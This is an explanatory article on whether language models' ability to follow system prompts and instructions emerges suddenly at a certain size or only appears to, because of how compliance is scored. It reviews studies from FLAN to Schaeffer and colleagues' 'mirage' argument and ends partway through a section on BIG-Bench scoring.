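# Following system prompts: an emergent ability of larger models or a measurement artifact?

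## What is system-prompt steerability, and what would make it emergent?

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a language model. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), an empirical study of such prompts, describes them as a standing layer that fixes an assistant's identity, tools and output format, along with the requests it should refuse. A system prompt changes behaviour without retraining, so a developer can turn one general model into many products. Small models often ignore these instructions, while large ones mostly follow them. Researchers disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly at a certain size or grow steadily and only look sudden because of how they are scored.

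*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a test of whether two models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family would follow a system prompt telling them to answer only in French. Each model wrote samples of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed in French throughout in 31% of samples, and the model with 1.5 billion did so in 84%. In eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English, the larger model stayed in French throughout in 78% of cases.

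So a threefold increase in size nearly tripled the compliance rate, the share of test cases in which the response follows the instruction. With only two models, we can't tell whether compliance rises suddenly or gradually with size.

### How a model produces a reply

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the distribution of the next token $x_t$ as $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The system prompt is the first part of that text, and it can affect the reply only by shifting these probabilities. For instance, an instruction to reply in French can make "Le" more likely than "The" as the first word.

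A "larger" model can mean one with more parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, or one trained with more compute, which is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

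Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, so it can continue documents but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Post-training on instructions, demonstrations and feedback then turns it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions written in French although its post-training data was almost entirely English. Those instructions were in an ordinary prompt, not a system prompt.

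A chat template sets the system prompt apart from the rest of a conversation by marking the start of the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's reply with different special markers. The model receives the whole conversation as a single run of tokens, so only the markers and the position distinguish a developer's instruction from the same sentence typed by a user. Templates differ between developers. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5 template includes a default system prompt, while the later Qwen3 models specify none. A test "without a system prompt" may therefore include a default one for some model families but not for others.

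Finally, software has to pick tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a temperature setting has flattened or sharpened them. The choice matters more than one might expect. Imagine that a small model gives "Le" a probability of 45% and "The" 55%, and that a slightly larger model reverses the two figures. Under sampling, the share of replies that open in French rises from 45% to 55%. Under greedy decoding it goes from none to all. (With many different questions the switch comes at different sizes, and the curve softens again.)

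Decoding methods vary between studies. Dong and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, while the InstructGPT researchers sampled at a temperature of 1. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* that high temperatures made replies in the wrong language more common, though they tested requests in the user's message. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the decoding method.

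### In-context steerability

In-context steerability is how far text in the input moves a model's behaviour toward what that text asks for, without changing the model's weights (parameters). Measuring it means comparing the compliant response, which does what the instruction asks, with the default response, which the model would give without the instruction.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Spectrum Tuning* for something broader than obeying a system prompt. Their steering text describes a task, usually with examples. For instance, the model might be given a person's past survey answers and have to predict that person's next answer. Steering in this sense requires the model to override its prior expectations using new information, whereas other prompts only draw out knowledge or skill it already has. The models they trained use a template with description, input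 and output slots instead of the usual system, user and assistant roles, so their findings may not carry over to system prompts.

The French instruction falls partly on both sides of their distinction. To comply, a model needs to know enough French to write the answer, and the instruction has to outweigh the model's tendency to answer English questions in English. A small model might fail for either reason. Asking it the same question in French, with no instruction, would help show which.

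Closer to the present subject is the "prompt steerability" of Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They put one or more statements of principle into the system prompt, for example about the importance of thorough work, and then ask yes-or-no questions in the user's message. Their index for steering in the positive direction is

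$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat p^{+}) - W(p_k,\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

Here $p$ describes the model's behaviour without steering, and $p_k$ describes its behaviour with $k$ statements in the system prompt. The terms $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ are the extremes at which every answer points one way or the other, and $W$ is a distance between distributions. A score of zero means the system prompt had no effect, and a negative score means it moved the model away from the intended direction. The index measures movement away from the default, so a model that was already thorough scores zero if it stays equally thorough. Dong and colleagues ran this benchmark on newer models and called the result in-context steerability, extending the term to system prompts.

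Following an instruction also differs from prioritizing it over a conflicting one. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on constraints such as replying only in French. With a single constraint, the models complied in roughly 75% to 91% of cases. When the system prompt contained one constraint and the user's message contained its opposite, average obedience to the system prompt fell to between 9.6% and 45.8%. The French example tests only whether a model follows an instruction, because the user writes in English but does not ask for a reply in English.

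### Sharpness and unpredictability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the usual definition of emergence, which is that an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the small models. They expect performance to stay near random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, and to be well above random guessing after that. They measure scale by training compute or number of parameters, which usually but not always rise together. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took similar compute to train.

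In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo split this definition into sharpness, where the ability goes from absent to present seemingly at once, and unpredictability, where nobody could foresee the model size at which this happens. They doubt that language models show either property, and attribute the appearance of both to how abilities are scored.

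Neither property has an obvious meaning for system prompts. On a multiple-choice test, an ability is "absent" when the model does no better than random guessing. For the French instruction, the natural baseline is how often the model would reply in French without it, which is close to never for an English question. By that standard, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which replied in French 31% of the time, already has some of the ability and may have most of it. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the system prompt without changing its weights, the French share rose to 94%. The model could already reply in French, but the system prompt had too little influence on its output.

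The inference from "absent in small models" to "unpredictable" is weaker than it looks, because a steep curve can follow a simple rule. Suppose that every doubling in size multiplies the ratio of compliant to non-compliant replies by ten:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate (invented) | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Plotted, this looks like an ability that arrives somewhere between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Yet anyone who knew the form of the rule and had measured the two smallest models precisely could have filled in the rest. In symbols, with $r$ for the compliance rate and $N$ for the number of parameters,

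$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \alpha + \beta \log N$$

A large $\beta$ makes the curve steep but not unpredictable. Forecasting it is hard in practice because the forecast depends on distinguishing 1% from 9% and on having guessed the curve's form correctly.

Real abilities sometimes behave like this. Ruan and colleagues took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and tested them using task prompts with no system prompt. They fitted S-shaped curves to the results of the weaker models in a large collection of pretrained models. The curves forecast the stronger models' results accurately when the horizontal axis was a general ability score drawn from other benchmarks, but much less accurately when it was training compute. A claim that an ability is unpredictable therefore needs to specify which measurement was used to predict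 it.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts another case, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of coding problems from models trained with a thousand times less compute, although performance on individual problems did not always follow the trend. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies abrupt changes during training rather than across model sizes. It tracked a precursor inside the model to forecast when induction heads would form, which are internal components that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

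Smooth improvement doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on particular tasks remains hard to extrapolate, even with carefully built metrics. Researchers have also failed to foresee some abilities. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's design or training objective. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

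A minority wants to drop abruptness from the definition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue from the science of complex systems that emergence requires a new, simpler description of what happens inside the system, but not a sudden change. Fluid dynamics, for example, replaces the tracking of single molecules. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt this standard and find that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it. The point is fair, but a developer who wants to know whether the next larger model will obey a system prompt needs to know how sharply and unpredictably the ability appears.

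### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of emergence tend to conflate three claims: that larger models comply more, that compliance rises abruptly with size, and that size causes the rise. Each claim can be true without the one after it.

The easiest question to check is whether larger models comply more. Researchers can give the same system prompts to several sizes of one model family and see whether compliance rises with size, stays flat or falls. Dong and colleagues did this with a single persona statement in the system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, steerability was 0.60, 0.69 and 0.76 for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), which steered models with framing text in the prompt, instead found patterns that generally held steady across sizes within a family. The trend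 can also depend on what the instruction asks for. When Dong and colleagues used system prompts to tell the same three Qwen models to imitate a student who is weak at mathematics, the models still solved 88%, 91% and 94.5% of the problems, so the largest model followed the instruction least well.

To tell whether the rise is abrupt, researchers need to test many models close together in size and use a continuous metric, meaning a score that can register small changes. If the rise is abrupt, the score stays flat over several sizes and then covers most of its range in one narrow step, which remains when researchers test more models in between. If it is gradual, the scores of the added models fall on a slope. The three persona scores show no jump, but they begin at 7 billion parameters, well above the sizes at which the French case changed so much. To tell whether the rise is unpredictable,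 researchers also need to fit a curve to the small models' scores and publish the forecast before anyone scores the large ones.

Showing that size is the cause would require training models that differ only in size. Released families only approximate this, since their larger members may also differ in data and post-training. Some smaller models also score higher than larger ones, which is evidence against size as the sole cause. In Miehling and colleagues' results for system prompts, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.22 in the positive direction, against 0.12 for a 13-billion-parameter model from IBM. Training can also change the score while size stays fixed. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 37.7 to 65.7 on one benchmark after additional post-training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution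 of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to post-training as a reason for large differences among models with similar training compute. However, Sorensen and colleagues found that standard post-training often reduced steerability in their wider sense.

Size and training may also interact, so that some kinds of post-training work only on models that are large enough. The catalogue by Wei and colleagues includes one such case, a method of training on instructions that helped only the larger models.

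## Which results suggested that models begin to follow instructions at a certain size?

In that method, instruction tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. It led to the first of several claims, made between 2021 and 2024, that models begin to follow instructions at a particular size. The results are now dated. The models behind them are obsolete, and the Qwen2.5 model that kept to French in 84% of samples has 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than any threshold these studies proposed. But the idea of a size threshold for following instructions comes from these studies, as does much of the evidence against it.

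None of the studies used a system prompt. The researchers put the instruction in the task text or the user's message, or gave examples instead.

### Instruction tuning and new tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google asked whether a model trained on instructions for some tasks can follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They then trained a model, which they called FLAN, on some clusters and tested it on the others.

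To study the effect of size, Wei and colleagues tuned five versions of a Google model, with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, on about 40 tasks each. They then measured average performance on three clusters of tasks left out of training: answering questions from memory, commonsense reasoning, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts gave the instruction in the task text and included no worked examples. Tuning improved performance substantially at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

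This finding concerns only how much one kind of training adds to a score, so it doesn't show that small models can't follow instructions. A model can understand a trivia question and still miss it because it doesn't know the answer. The tasks also didn't require the model to override a default response, as it must when a system prompt asks for French. And because no model had between 8 and 68 billion parameters, the training could have gone from harmful to helpful anywhere in that range, gradually or all at once.

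A month later, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, obtained the benefit in much smaller models. They trained their model, T0, in versions with 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. For each test question they took the most probable answer option as the model's answer, and they reported the median accuracy over several wordings of the instruction. Training on prompted tasks helped at both sizes. The 11-billion-parameter T0 matched or beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task that T0 had not trained on.

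Webson and colleagues were surprised that their results conflicted with FLAN's and offered two possible reasons. They started from T5, a Google model trained first to fill gaps in text and only later to continue it, whereas FLAN started from a model trained only to predict the next token. Their instructions also varied more in length and style. They did not test which difference mattered, but either explanation would mean that the failure at 8 billion parameters came from how Google had trained the model and not from its size alone.

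They also showed that results can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. They gave GPT-3 ten versions of the prompt for one two-answer dataset. It scored 58.8% with one version, but its median score with the other nine was about 53%, barely better than guessing. Researchers who each tested only one version could have disagreed about whether the model had the ability at all.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

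In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic came closer to testing a system prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they placed a 4,600-word text before each query, consisting of fourteen invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful, accurate assistant. The text took the place of a system prompt and did part of its job by giving the model a character to maintain. But it demonstrated the behaviour instead of asking for it, and the models were text predictors without post-training.

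The seven models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than most in this history.

The main evaluation had only about 200 items, which the researchers wrote themselves: roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category of other behaviours. Each item had a query and a better and a worse response. The model's choice was the response $a$ with the higher value of

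$$I(a,q) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

where $q$ is the query. This measures how much more probable the response becomes once the model has seen the query. Long responses are improbable in any context, and dividing by $P(a)$ keeps them from losing on length alone. The score was then the share of items on which the model chose the better response. So the researchers computed a continuous quantity for every item but counted only which side of zero the difference fell on. With 50 items in a category, a single changed choice moves the score by two percentage points.

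The prompt raised accuracy, especially for larger models. Harmlessness improved too, although none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

Other measures gave curves of different shapes. In one test, the models continued passages from a public collection, and an automated detector rated the toxicity of their continuations. When the passage was toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, and Askell and colleagues wrote that the larger reduction "emerges at 12B parameters". But without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with size, so there was also more toxicity to reduce in the larger models.

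The prompt made the smaller models worse at writing Python functions but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better at it. The researchers presumed that the long prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, however, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy with no clear dependence on model size.

Human judgments showed no threshold. Askell and colleagues had paid raters make about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of prompted models, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. The researchers attributed this plateau to hurried raters, not to equally capable models. Because every model had a prompt, the ratings don't measure how much the prompt contributed to the models' performance.

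### An entry in the catalogue

The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities included FLAN, and Jason Wei led both projects. Wei and colleagues extended their definition of emergence to techniques, counting a technique as emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Their table lists "Instruction following (finetuning)" as emerging at 68 billion parameters and $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations of training compute.

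Those are the figures for the smallest FLAN model that benefited from instruction tuning. The largest model that did worse after instruction tuning had used $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations in training, about a nineteenth as many, and the experiment provides no results for the range between. In the catalogue's passage on instruction following, Wei and colleagues note that the T0 researchers had produced the behaviour in smaller models. Elsewhere they warn that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed and that better training data, for instance, may lower it. Still, a reader who looked only at the table would have concluded that instruction following begins at 68 billion parameters.

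Better data did lower the size threshold. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the training recipe behind Flan-T5, a series of T5 models that Google had tuned on 1,836 tasks. Given only an instruction and the question, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing yields 25%. OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1%. The same 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 41.4% when tuned on the original FLAN data, so the newer recipe added about nine points at the same size. The results also cast doubt on another entry in the catalogue, which lists the ability to beat guessing on MMLU as emerging in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters.

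The Flan-T5 experiments also count against the capacity explanation. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, then 1,800 tasks should exceed the capacity of one a thirtieth that size. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on sets ranging from 8 tasks to all 1,800. On MMLU, which was not among the training tasks, every size except the smallest did best with the full set, including a model with fewer than 300 million parameters. They did find a sign of limited capacity on tasks that were included in the training, where scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in the larger models.

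By early 2023, the original claim held only for one series of models tuned with one recipe, in which only the larger models had benefited from the tuning.

### Models told to avoid bias

The best-known threshold comes from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, February 2023), which tested whether models give less biased answers when told to. The eight Anthropic models in the study had 0.81, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. All had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. The feedback data was the same at every size.

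The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the model received only a question. In the second, the user's message ended with a request to avoid bias and stereotypes. In the third, the model also wrote out how it might avoid them before answering, a technique called chain of thought. The researchers concluded that a model's capacity to correct itself "emerges at 22B model parameters".

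One of their tests was BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text does not reveal this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In BBQ's standard definition, the bias score for such questions is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{definite}}} - 1\right)$$

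where $n_{\text{definite}}$ counts the answers that name one of the people and $n_{\text{stereotyped}}$ counts those among them that match the stereotype. If a model gives the right answer half the time and follows the stereotype in 70% of the rest, its score is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. A score of 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, and −1 that every answer goes against it.

A model gets a bias score of zero if it always recognizes that the question has no answer, but also if it guesses at random, because its wrong answers then fall evenly on both sides. Without the instruction, the score stayed at or near zero in the smaller models, then rose abruptly starting at 22 billion parameters, reaching about 0.20. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut the score by about 43%, or by about 84% when combined with chain of thought.

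The BBQ curve is therefore abrupt even though the score is graded, but the abrupt change is the growth of bias in models that received no instruction. Below 22 billion parameters, there was hardly any measured bias for the instruction to remove, so the test could not have shown whether those models followed it. Accuracy on the same questions does not have this problem, since random guessing gets only a third of them right. In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy rose with size in every condition and was highest with chain of thought. They describe no threshold there.

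Their pronoun test is better evidence. It uses Winogender, a set of sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a nurse tells a patient that a shift is about to end, with a blank before "shift". The model assigns probabilities to "his", "her" and "their". Across 60 occupations and 180 sentences, the researchers computed the correlation $\rho$ between the probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in that occupation according to US labour statistics. A value of 1 means the model's pronouns track the statistics perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

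Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so the small models had as much room for improvement as the large ones. The request to avoid stereotyping lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. With chain of thought, it came close to 0 at 175 billion. When the researchers instead told the model which percentages to match, the correlation approached 1 at that size, so instructions could move the largest model's correlation in either direction. This is a real onset on a graded measure, and it falls between neighbouring model sizes of 13 and 22 billion parameters. The effect then kept growing with size.

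Even so, a correlation can hide partial obedience. Suppose that a small model responds to the instruction by halving the probability of "her" in every sentence and giving the difference to "their". That would be a large move toward what the user asked for. Yet multiplying every probability by the same positive number leaves a correlation exactly as it was:

$$\rho(c\,p,\; w) = \rho(p,\; w) \quad \text{for any } c > 0$$

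Here $p$ stands for the model's probabilities of a female pronoun and $w$ for the shares of women. The correlation changes only when the pattern across occupations changes. Ganguli and colleagues published the pronoun probabilities for the 175-billion-parameter model, which did mostly write "their". It is not known whether smaller models had begun to do the same, but their pronoun probabilities could settle the question.

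In the last experiment, the change appeared at a different size, 52 billion parameters. The researchers asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and compared the probability of "yes" for Black and white students with otherwise identical records. Below 52 billion parameters, the difference was close to zero with or without an instruction to be fair. At 52 billion, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students without the instruction, and about 5 points more likely with it. As with BBQ, the small models showed no discrimination to correct, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have followed the instruction.

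Training also changed the result in this experiment when model size was held fixed. Given the instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model still disfavoured Black students by 15 points after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, but favoured them by 10 points after 1,000 steps. The wording of the instruction may also matter, but Ganguli and colleagues did not test variations systematically.

### Following examples against expectation

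In a March 2023 study, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested how models respond when their input conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give, which is close to the choice between a compliant and a default response. They gave models sixteen examples of each label, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and then a new item to label. In the key condition, they swapped all the labels, so that glowing reviews were marked negative. The models received no instruction and had to infer the reversal from the examples.

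The researchers scored answers to 100 test items per dataset against the original labels, so a model's accuracy stays high if it ignores the examples and falls below 50% if it follows them. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 but barely changed for small models. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override expectations in this way emerges with scale.

GPT-3 fits that conclusion badly. The accuracy of its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to around 50%. Because all the GPT-3 models behaved alike, the researchers counted every one of them as "small". That makes the argument partly circular, since a large model that failed would be counted as small. The 50% cut-off also counts a model as failing when its answers drop from mostly right to half right, even though the examples have influenced it substantially.

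Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they share their training data and differ only in size (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). When the labels in the examples were swapped, their accuracy fell as low as 31%. But the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, called Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance, even at 540 billion parameters. Training to follow instructions had made the models less likely to follow examples that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the labels.

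In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can use correctly only by learning from the examples. Even within the PaLM family, the size at which models beat guessing depended on the dataset. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance and only the largest succeeded. For detecting hate speech, performance jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On several other datasets, even small models did better than chance.

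### The threshold falls to 3.8 billion

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (October 2024), Liu, Xue and colleagues returned to the claim about 22 billion parameters. They tested seven models from four families: GPT-2 with 355 and 774 million parameters, OLMo with 1 billion, Microsoft's Phi-3 with 3.8 billion, and Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion. Like Ganguli's group, they put the request to avoid bias in the user's message and used Winogender and four of BBQ's nine categories.

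Winogender and BBQ answers were scored more strictly, as either right or wrong. A Winogender answer counted as fair only if it began with "they", "their" or "them", and a BBQ answer counted only if it stated that the question could not be answered.

Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters became fairer when asked to be fair. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo became less fair, and the two GPT-2 models could not answer in the required format, so their scores were near zero from the start. Liu and colleagues put the threshold at 3.8 billion. On BBQ, however, Phi-3 beat all three Llama-2 models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, both with and without the instruction, which Liu and colleagues credited to Phi-3's safety training.

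They also tried to separate two abilities that Ganguli and colleagues thought large models gain together: following instructions and understanding ideas such as stereotyping. One version of the instruction told the model to answer with "they", which requires no understanding of bias. With this version, all the models with at least 3.8 billion parameters scored perfectly, but the smaller ones still did not. Another version mentioned stereotypes about occupations. It helped the smaller successful models more than the 70-billion-parameter one, which was already close to the maximum score. So part of the gap that had seemed to come from model size came from the request not being explicit enough.

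Another version asked for biased answers, and model size did not predict compliance. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models became more biased on every task. The 13-billion-parameter model became more biased on Winogender but fairer on questions about religion and physical appearance. Liu and colleagues guessed that its safety training made it fairer on those questions. Low compliance with such an instruction may therefore result from training to refuse rather than an inability to comply.

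The two studies measured different things, so their figures of 22 billion and 3.8 billion parameters are not successive estimates of the same number. A model that guesses at random on BBQ gets the ideal bias score of zero under the first method and so cannot improve, but under the second it gets only about a third of the answers right and can improve a lot. The pronoun tests also differ. A model that chose between "his" and "her" at random would look unbiased when measured by correlation but would fail every item under the stricter rule.

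The models are not comparable either. GPT-2 and the OLMo model were trained only to predict text, while Phi-3 had also been post-trained as an assistant, so the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters also separates models without post-training from those with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open model family covered the whole size range with one design and training procedure, but they still state their conclusion in terms of size.

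The brackets around each reported onset show how loosely the experiments pinned it down:

| Reported effect | Where the steering text stood | Largest model without it | Smallest model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning helps on new tasks (FLAN, Wei and colleagues) | Task text | 8 billion | 68 billion |
| The same, for T0 (Webson and colleagues) | Task text | None found | 3 billion |
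| Prompt improves programming (Askell and colleagues) | Example conversations before the query | 2.7 billion | 13 billion |
| Instruction lowers pronoun correlation (Ganguli and colleagues) | User's message | 13 billion | 22 billion |
| PaLM learns arbitrary labels for sentence pairs (Lu and colleagues) | Examples | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| Instruction makes answers fairer (Liu and colleagues) | User's message | 1 billion | 3.8 billion |

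Phi-3 avoids stereotypes when asked and has only 3.8 billion parameters, so models do not need 22 billion to do this. T0 and Flan-T5 were similar counterexamples to the catalogue's figure of 68 billion. But the study does not establish 3.8 billion as the new minimum, because it includes no smaller models that had similar training and still failed.

A defender of emergence can reply that the threshold always depended on how a model was trained, as the 2022 catalogue allowed. This reply is consistent and saves the claim from the counterexamples, but it means that each threshold holds for only one model family and one training recipe. A developer with a new model has to find the threshold again.

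Nor does a falling threshold reveal whether the change is abrupt. Take the invented rule for compliance from the previous section, $\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \alpha + \beta \log N$. Compliance reaches 50% when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at the size

$$N^{*} = e^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

Better training that raises $\alpha$ equally at all sizes lowers $N^{*}$ without changing the steepness $\beta$, so the threshold could fall from 22 to 3.8 billion parameters whether the curve is a gentle slope or nearly a step. Estimating $\beta$ requires models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. Among the studies of instructions in the user's message, only the one by Ganguli and colleagues had these, and its clearest onset appeared in a correlation that a uniform shift away from gendered pronouns would not change.

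## How can a pass-or-fail score turn steady improvement into a jump?

A pass-or-fail score, like correlation, can hide gradual change. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported jumps come from scores that give full credit for a perfect answer and none for anything less. Under such a score, a model family can improve steadily while its results stay near zero for several sizes and then climb. They tested this on arithmetic, a large benchmark and image models, but not on system prompts. The argument still matters for system prompts because most measures of compliance have a cut-off.

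### From smooth loss to a late rise

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Loss here means minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose that it falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, with positive constants $c$ and $k$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-k}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only as an illustration. The probability of a correct token is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly toward 1.

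Now suppose that a response of $L$ tokens earns credit only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of credit is

$$P(\text{all correct}) \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

A score with partial credit could instead count the wrong tokens, of which there are $L(1-p)$ on average. For a response of 20 tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Probability that each token is correct | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
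|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all 20 are correct | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first model gets four out of five tokens right but produces a perfect response only about once in a hundred attempts, so the pass-or-fail score makes it look almost unable to do the task.

In this formula, longer responses slide the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, if the size axis is logarithmic, as it usually is. Multiplying $L$ has the same effect as increasing $c$, and the loss still has to fall about 22-fold to take the success rate from 10% to 90%. Length does change which part of the curve the tested models cover. The small models already succeed fairly often on short answers, so the rise looks like ordinary progress. On long answers, the same models score near zero, and the ability looks absent until a model is large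 enough to reach the rising part of the curve.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the rise also looks more abrupt when the test set is too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero, and when there are too few large models to fill in the climbing part of the curve.

The French example from the first section shows that a pass-or-fail score can make a difference between models look dramatic, while a continuous score can make the same difference look negligible. The smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models stayed in French throughout 2,048 tokens in 31% and 84% of samples, respectively. If every token carried the same independent risk of a slip into another language, the models would stay in French on 99.943% and 99.991% of tokens. The gap would then be about a twentieth of a percentage point per token, compared with 53 points per response. Under the same assumption, the smaller model would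 slip nearly seven times as often as the larger one.

### Arithmetic with partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When only an exact answer counted, performance on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump.

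The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the smallest number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn an output into the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size. Edit distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula $L(1-p)$ predicts. Since the outputs had not changed, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two curves.

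They also went back to the exact-match score and generated more problems. A test with 100 problems can't measure a success rate between zero and 1%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on it. With the extra problems, all four models, including the smallest, did better than chance. Their accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, in line with $p^L$. This result undermines the "absent in small models" half of the definition of emergence even under the pass-or-fail score, because the small models could do the sums, though rarely.

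### Two scores behind most of the jumps

The researchers could not access other model families with reported jumps, so their second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if an ability really appears at some model size, the jump should show up under any reasonable score, whereas jumps produced by the scoring should cluster under particular scores.

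To find candidates, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project that compares the total change in performance with a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

$$E = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

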